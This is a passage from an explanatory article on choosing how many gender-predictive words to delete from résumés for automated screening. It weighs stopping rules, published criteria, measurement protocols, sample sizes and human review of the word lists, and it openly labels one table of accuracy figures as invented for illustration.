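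American employers can't ignore unequal results either. An April 2025 executive order told federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal outcomes without proof of intent, but it did not repeal the law that allows applicants to bring such cases themselves. Word removal is easier to defend in this respect because, although the developer uses gender labels to build and test the lexicon, the screener applies the same rule to every applicant without being told anyone's gender.

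## Choosing how many words to remove

After ranking words by how well they predict gender, a developer has to decide how many to remove. Let k be the number of words removed, starting from the top of the ranking. L(k) is the leakage that remains, and A(k) is the screener's task accuracy on the same shortened text. Both tend to fall as k increases. A *stopping rule* uses these curves to choose k. Every such rule contains a value judgement, because the data can't determine how much accuracy an employer should give up to hide more gender information.

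### No natural stopping point for the résumés

Choosing how many words to remove would be easy if leakage fell steeply and then levelled off, as it nearly did for the hospital notes after 268 words. The leakage curve for the American résumés has no such bend. The table shows each drop in AUROC per thousand words removed, calculated from Parasurama and Sedoc's measurements.

| Words removed | Drop in AUROC | Drop per thousand words |
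| --- | --- | --- |
| First 100 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 100 to 500 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 500 to 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 to 2,000 | 0.00 | 0 |
| 2,000 to 5,000 | 0.02 | 0.007 |
| 5,000 to 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.008 |
| 10,000 to 20,000 | 0.08 | 0.008 |
| 20,000 to 30,000 | 0.04 | 0.004 |
| 30,000 to 40,000 | 0.06 | 0.006 |

The early rates are rough because the paper rounds AUROC to two decimals. The true drop from removing the first 100 words could be between almost nothing and 0.02, and rounding may also explain why removing the second thousand appears to have no effect. Still, removing the first few hundred words clearly has the largest effect per word. Removing the first 500 lowered the AUROC by 0.03, and later drops of that size took nearly 5,000 words on average.

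The rate stays between 0.004 and 0.008 from 2,000 words to 40,000, and it is as high between 10,000 and 20,000 words as between 5,000 and 10,000. Leakage alone therefore gives no reason to stop at 10,000 words instead of 20,000 or 40,000. The reason has to come from the screener's performance, which held up until leakage reached about 0.7. Linear interpolation between the published values for 10,000 and 20,000 words puts that point at about 12,500 words. All these figures come from a frozen test, so the curve could have a different shape after retraining.

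### Comparing the rules

Parasurama and Sedoc plot screening performance but don't list the values. To compare the rules, the next table combines their leakage figures with invented accuracy figures that fit their description. Accuracy is also measured as AUROC here, so a screener that scores 0.50 does no better than chance.

| Words removed, k | Leakage, L(k) | Accuracy, A(k) (invented) |
| --- | --- | --- |
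| 0 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| 5,000 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 10,000 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| 20,000 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 30,000 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| 40,000 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

An employer who cares most about keeping a working screener can set a tolerance, ε, and take the longest list for which

A(0) − A(k) ≤ ε.

A tolerance of 0.01 allows removing 10,000 words, and one of 0.05 allows removing 20,000. Choosing the tolerance is a value judgement about how much worse a screener the employer will accept. The rule is misleading when accuracy is measured by agreement with biased recruiters. In the earlier example of 200 applicants, a screener that judged everyone correctly agreed with the recruiters only 90% of the time, so a tolerance of 0.05 would have ruled it out.

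Choosing the longest list can also delete words without reducing leakage, as may have happened with the second thousand. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* defines a better goal, "relaxed" erasure, which is the lowest leakage possible while usefulness stays at or above a set level. The paper measures usefulness by how much the result still reveals about the original data, so someone building a screener would have to use task accuracy instead.

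The opposite approach is to set a leakage target and remove the shortest list of words that meets it. A target of 0.65 requires removing 20,000 words and lowers accuracy by 0.04. A target of 0.60 requires removing 30,000 words and lowers accuracy by 0.13, so a slightly stricter target more than triples the loss. Whoever sets the target is deciding that gender must be hidden to a certain degree, regardless of how much accuracy is lost.

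A leakage target can also lead to less fair decisions. *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training* (2021) compared adversarial training with repeated projection, which removes one direction after another from a network's internal numbers. Projection left less leakage, 66.6% against 84.3%, but its true positive rate gap was larger, at 25.1 percentage points against 13.0, and its accuracy was lower. A developer who required leakage below 70% would have chosen projection despite both drawbacks.

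Data can meet a target set at the leakage floor and still reveal the attribute. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, the task was to detect a collapsed lung in chest X-rays, and the attribute to hide was whether the patient had a chest tube. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without one. The diagnosis alone therefore predicts the tube with an AUROC of 0.5 + (0.88 − 0.11) / 2, or about 0.89. After erasure, a classifier without access to the diagnosis scored below that figure, so the data would have met the target. But a classifier could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis.

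With a per-word threshold, the developer instead deletes every word whose gender score passes a cut-off, as with the tolerance τ in fair-tf-idf, and k is the number of words that pass. The employer can then explain each deletion without referring to the rest of the list. But the threshold doesn't account for how much a word matters for the job, and it leaves in the many weak clues that add up to a strong one. Some scores also depend on the amount of data. In the earlier example, a word used by 52% of women and 48% of men just missed the z-score cut-off with 1,000 résumés from each group. With 10,000 from each, its z-score would be 5.7 and the developer would delete it, even though the percentages are the same.

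A developer could apply a similar threshold to the curve and stop when removing another thousand words lowers leakage by less than, say, 0.005. With the published figures, this rule stops at 1,000 words because the curve flattens there, possibly only because of rounding. If the developer ignores that flat stretch, the rule stops at 20,000 words.

Another option is to combine the curves into one number and choose the k that minimises

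L(k) + λ × [A(0) − A(k)].

The weight λ sets the trade-off between accuracy and leakage. If λ is 2, losing 0.01 of accuracy is as bad as 0.02 more leakage. In the table, any λ above 2 means removing 10,000 words, and any λ between about 0.48 and 2 means removing 20,000. Below 0.48, the number jumps to 40,000, which makes the screener useless. No value of λ gives 30,000. An employer could therefore ruin the screener with a small change in λ, from 0.5 to 0.45. A λ chosen for AUROC also doesn't carry over to the Matthews correlation coefficient, because its meaning depends on the measure.

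Finally, the developer can set a limit on the gap in decisions and take the most accurate screener within it. This rule comes closest to what the employer wants, but it depends on which gap the employer chooses and how the developer combines the gaps for different jobs. *Fair Enough* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2023) lists a dozen ways of combining them. Suppose one word list leaves gaps of 2, 2, 2 and 14 percentage points in four jobs, and another leaves a gap of 8 in each. The first list has the smaller average, 5 against 8, but the larger maximum, 14 against 8. Choosing by the average therefore means accepting a serious disadvantage for women in one job in return for small gaps in the others.

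A limit on the true positive rate gap also needs a minimum accuracy, since a screener that selects people at random has no gap. If the recruiters who labeled the data held women to a higher standard, the gap doesn't count the qualified women they rejected.

For a résumé screener, the most sensible approach is to set the gap limit and the accuracy tolerance first, then choose the word list with the least leakage within jobs among those that meet both. This gives the screener's decisions priority over the leakage score, which is only indirect evidence of unfairness. If no list meets both conditions, word removal isn't enough for that screener.

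### How researchers have chosen

Published stopping criteria come mostly from work on removing attributes from a network's internal representations, where the developer chooses the number of rounds or the size of a penalty instead of the number of words. The problem of when to stop is the same, and researchers have not agreed on a standard answer. Han and colleagues found that some researchers chose the most accurate model, some set a minimum for accuracy or fairness, and others picked a point by looking at the curve of accuracy against fairness.

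*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020), which introduced repeated projection, calls its number of rounds "somehow arbitrary" and suggests using the curve to decide how much accuracy to give up. In one of its tests, accuracy barely fell for the first 180 rounds while the gap shrank a great deal, and after that accuracy dropped faster. A tolerance rule would work well on such a curve because any small ε gives nearly the same number of rounds.

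A more formal criterion is the *distance to the optimum*. It treats each model as a point on a graph, with accuracy on one axis and fairness on the other, and measures how far the point lies from an ideal one:

distance = √[(A* − A)² + (F* − F)²].

Here, F is 1 minus the gap, and A* and F* are the ideal values. *Towards Equal Opportunity Fairness through Adversarial Learning* (2022) recommends the distance for choosing between models and deciding when to stop training. The distance counts a point of accuracy as equal to a point of fairness, and the result can depend on the ideal values.

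*Balancing the Scales* (2024) uses two different ideals. To choose when to stop training, it sets the ideal accuracy and fairness at 1. To choose between settings, it uses the best accuracy and the best fairness that any model achieved, which were 0.811 and 0.929 for the biographies with 28 occupations. Suppose one word list gives an accuracy of 0.80 and a gap of 0.12, and a longer one gives 0.77 and 0.08. The shorter list is closer to the perfect score (0.233 against 0.244), but the longer list is closer to the best achieved values (0.042 against 0.050).

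Han and colleagues applied seven selection criteria to four debiasing methods on the biographies, and every method came out best under at least one criterion. For one adversarial method, the distance from a perfect score was 36.9 percentage points when they selected the model by that distance and 62.1 when they selected it by fairness alone. A company that chooses its criterion after seeing the results can therefore make almost any method look good.

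In 2026, Akbari and colleagues used a strict leakage target. They kept erasing until the best of several nonlinear attackers did little better than always guessing the more common group, and they plotted accuracy against leakage after every step. This target is a good test of an erasure method but a poor stopping rule for a résumé screener, because it doesn't limit the loss of accuracy. *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, also from 2026, fixed an acceptable margin for leakage before its main experiment. Any employer can also set its threshold in advance, whichever stopping rule it uses.

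### A protocol for measuring the curves

The rules are only as good as the curves. A developer can measure them as follows:

1. Write down the stopping rule and its limits.
2. Divide the applicants into four groups, for ranking words, training models, choosing k and a final test. Keep all documents from one person in the same group.
3. Rank the words using the first group and draw up lists of several lengths, such as 100, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 words.
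4. For each length, delete the words everywhere and train a new screener and at least two new leakage classifiers of different types.
5. On the third group, record the screener's accuracy, its decision gaps and the highest leakage score, both overall and within jobs.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 with random lists of equally frequent words.
7. Apply the rule, then measure the chosen list once on the final group.

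The final group is necessary because if a developer tests twenty lengths, one of the longer lists may stay within the accuracy tolerance by chance, and the developer can discover this only by testing the list on new applicants. Parasurama and Sedoc kept a tenth of their résumés for testing and another tenth for development decisions. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* goes further and trains its attackers on different people from those used to fit the eraser.

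Using several types of classifier guards against the weaknesses of any one type. A sensible minimum is a word-count model and a neural network that uses context, with the higher score reported.

Step 6 comes from research on whether a ranking identifies the words a model needs. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the idea of removing the inputs ranked as important, retraining the model, and comparing the drop in performance with the drop from random removal. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) adapted this to text in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*. They masked 10% of the words in each text, then 20%, and so on, retraining the model each time. If masking random words lowers performance just as much, the test gives no evidence that the ranking identifies the words the model needs.

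Comparing a gender lexicon with random word lists of the same size helps to interpret both the leakage and accuracy curves. Suppose that removing the lexicon's 10,000 words lowers leakage by 0.06 and accuracy by 0.03. If removing random lists lowers leakage by only 0.01 but accuracy by the same 0.03, the ranking is good at finding gendered words, and the accuracy loss comes from how many words were removed rather than which ones. If removing random lists barely affects accuracy, the lexicon contains unusually many job-relevant words, and reviewing it may recover some of the lost accuracy.

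The random words removed for comparison must be about as frequent as the listed ones. Most words in a vocabulary are rare, so deleting a purely random selection would hardly change the texts. The comparison stops working for very long lists. If a list contains 40,000 of the 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary, any random list of that length contains mostly the same words.

Madsen and colleagues also give a reason to rank the words again after each round of removal. In "The movie is great. I really liked it", a model may rely on "great" and give "liked" no importance. Once "great" is removed, the retrained model relies on "liked", but the old ranking still places it near the bottom. On one set of medical records, a common ranking method did better than random only when they recalculated it after each round. For a gender lexicon, re-ranking would catch "dance" after "ballet" is removed. Re-ranking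 takes more computing time, and they considered retraining after every word impractical, so they removed words in batches.

Step 5 includes leakage within jobs because it can exist even when the overall score is low. On the American résumés, the AUROC among applicants to the same job was only 0.01 below the overall figure with 10,000 words removed, and 0.02 below it with 40,000 removed. Matching men and women with similar backgrounds probably helped keep the two figures close, so they may differ more in an employer's unmatched pool.

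The average across jobs depends on the weights. Parasurama and Sedoc weighted each job by its number of applicants. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* weights each group by its number of pairs with one person from each side, which suits AUROC better. Suppose one job has 990 male and 10 female applicants, and another has 100 of each. Weighting by applicants makes the first job count five times as much as the second, even though its score depends on only ten women. Weighting by pairs makes the two jobs count almost equally, because the first has 9,900 pairs of one man and one woman and the second has 10,000. The developer should also check the larger jobs one by one, because an average can hide a job where gender is easy to predict.

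### How many résumés the test needs

A leakage score from a small test can be wrong by more than the differences the developer is trying to measure. If a classifier is only guessing, and the test contains n₁ women and n₂ men, the standard error of its AUROC is

√[(n₁ + n₂ + 1) / (12 × n₁ × n₂)].

The table gives the standard error for groups of equal size. Its last column is the AUROC at which a result differs from guessing at the usual 5% significance level.

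| Résumés per group | Standard error at chance | Clearly above guessing from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 0.058 | 0.61 |
| 200 | 0.029 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.53 |
| 17,400 | 0.003 | 0.51 |

A tenth of Parasurama and Sedoc's matched résumés is about 17,400 from each gender. In a test of that size, their final score of 0.54 is about 13 standard errors above 0.5, the score expected from guessing, so some gender information certainly remained. With 200 résumés from each gender, a score of 0.55 is less than two standard errors above 0.5, and the developer couldn't tell it from guessing.

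If a company stops removing words once leakage is "not significantly different from chance", a smaller test makes the rule easier to meet. With 50 résumés per group, a word list that left an AUROC of 0.58 would often pass. The company should instead require the upper end of the confidence interval to lie below the target. With 200 résumés per group, a score of 0.50 is compatible with a true value of nearly 0.56, so it would meet a target of 0.60 but not 0.55. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true AUROC of 0.55, a test needs about 520 résumés from each gender.

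Measuring accuracy and gaps also requires large samples. Suppose two screeners are about equally accurate, but only one of them is right on 10% of applicants. With 400 test applicants, the difference between their accuracies has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the test can't confirm that the difference is within a one-point tolerance. With 10,000 applicants, the standard error is 0.3 points. The true positive rate gap is calculated only from qualified applicants. If a screener recognises 70% of them, the gap measured on 100 qualified men and 100 qualified women has a standard error of 6.5 points.

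These calculations cover only the chance variation in which people are in the test set. Training adds more variation, because a network's score changes slightly with its random starting weights and the order of the training texts. Madsen and colleagues and Akbari and colleagues both repeated their experiments five times for this reason. An employer with few applicants may have to combine several years of applications or remove only a short list of obvious words, because it can't measure the effect of a longer list.

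### Reviewing the list

Minot and colleagues suggest letting the people with a stake in the trade-off settle it by comparing lists of different lengths and looking through the deleted words. They note that doctors and patients can read such a list as easily as engineers can. They don't work out how to run such a review, and at ten seconds per word, reading a list of 12,500 words takes about 35 hours.

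Reviewers can concentrate on the words added between the last acceptable list and the next one, where accuracy starts to fall. They should also check any word higher up the list that strongly predicts the task label. For each word, a recruiter can ask whether they would mention it when explaining to a rejected applicant why someone else was better qualified.

In Parasurama and Sedoc's list, "fantasy" and "pinterest" would probably fail that test for most programming jobs. "Multivariable" and "discrete", which predict men, probably come from the names of mathematics courses, and a recruiter could defend using both. The two words that best predict women, "hopper" and "grace", probably refer to the Grace Hopper Celebration, a conference for women in computing. Deleting them removes a professional activity from women's résumés, but keeping them reveals gender. Replacing the name with "computing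 conference" would keep most of the information relevant to the job and hide most of the clue to gender.

Automatic methods can't draw these distinctions. When Ravfogel and colleagues applied repeated projection to biographies, the hundred words it changed most included "his" and "mrs.", but also "surgery", "nursing", "engineering", "and", and the comma.

Reviewers should judge only whether a word is relevant to the job. Physicians couldn't guess patients' race from redacted notes, which suggests that the data are a better guide than reviewers to whether a word predicts gender. Hiding which gender each word predicts also helps keep recruiters from defending the vocabulary of the group that usually gets hired. For the same reason, a recruiter who wants to keep a word should be able to name a related duty in the vacancy, and not just say that successful applicants often use it.

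Two people who know the job can review the words separately and discuss only the ones they disagree on. If they still disagree about a word, the developer can train the screener with and without it and its close synonyms, then compare accuracy and gender gaps. If the results are too close to tell apart, the company needs a default it chose beforehand, such as deleting the word unless it appears in the job description.

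For each disputed word, the company should record the vacancy, the gender and task scores, the decision, the reason, the reviewers and the date. A later reviewer can see whether the reason still applies, and an auditor can see whether the company defended men's words more often than women's. Restoring words restores some leakage, so the developer has to measure both curves again after the review.

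### When to rebuild the list

A list is specific to the jobs, applicants and models that the developer used to build it. A company that starts hiring receptionists can't reuse a list that it reviewed for programming jobs, because "receptionist" is now a qualification. If the applicant pool changes, an old list may also delete harmless words and miss new clues. The gender clues that Elazar and Goldberg's attacker learned from one group of Twitter users were of little use on other people's writing.

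Akbari and colleagues found another problem with unrepresentative data. They changed a collection of tweets so that one group wrote most of the happy ones and another wrote most of the sad ones. The more they skewed the collection, the more accuracy their method lost when hiding which group each writer belonged to. A company whose early applicants for a job were nearly all men may be able to build a less damaging list of words to remove once its applicant pool is more balanced.

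The curves also need to be redrawn for a new screening model, even if the words and applicants stay the same. Akbari and colleagues found that more capable language models lost less accuracy in their tests. They conclude that the trade-off depends on what a particular model has learned as well as on how gender and occupation are related in the world. A value of k that suited BigBird in 2022 is therefore a weak guide to choosing k for a model from 2026.

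Résumés written with AI can change faster than any of these. If many applicants switch to a new writing tool, the clues may change within one hiring season.

A company can watch for all this by repeating the retrained test on recent applicants at fixed intervals and whenever it changes its screener. It should rebuild the list if leakage, accuracy or a decision gap goes outside the limits it set at the start. If a new list of the same length hides much more gender information than the old one, the old words have gone out of date. If both lists hide it equally badly, the clues to gender have probably become weaker and more numerous, and replacing the words won't help much.

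The regular test needs several hundred recent applicants of each gender who have agreed to state it, which a small company may take a year to collect. For AI-written résumés, the company can avoid this wait by giving a new language model the same job profiles with male and female names and looking for words that differ between the results, as Leininger and colleagues did.
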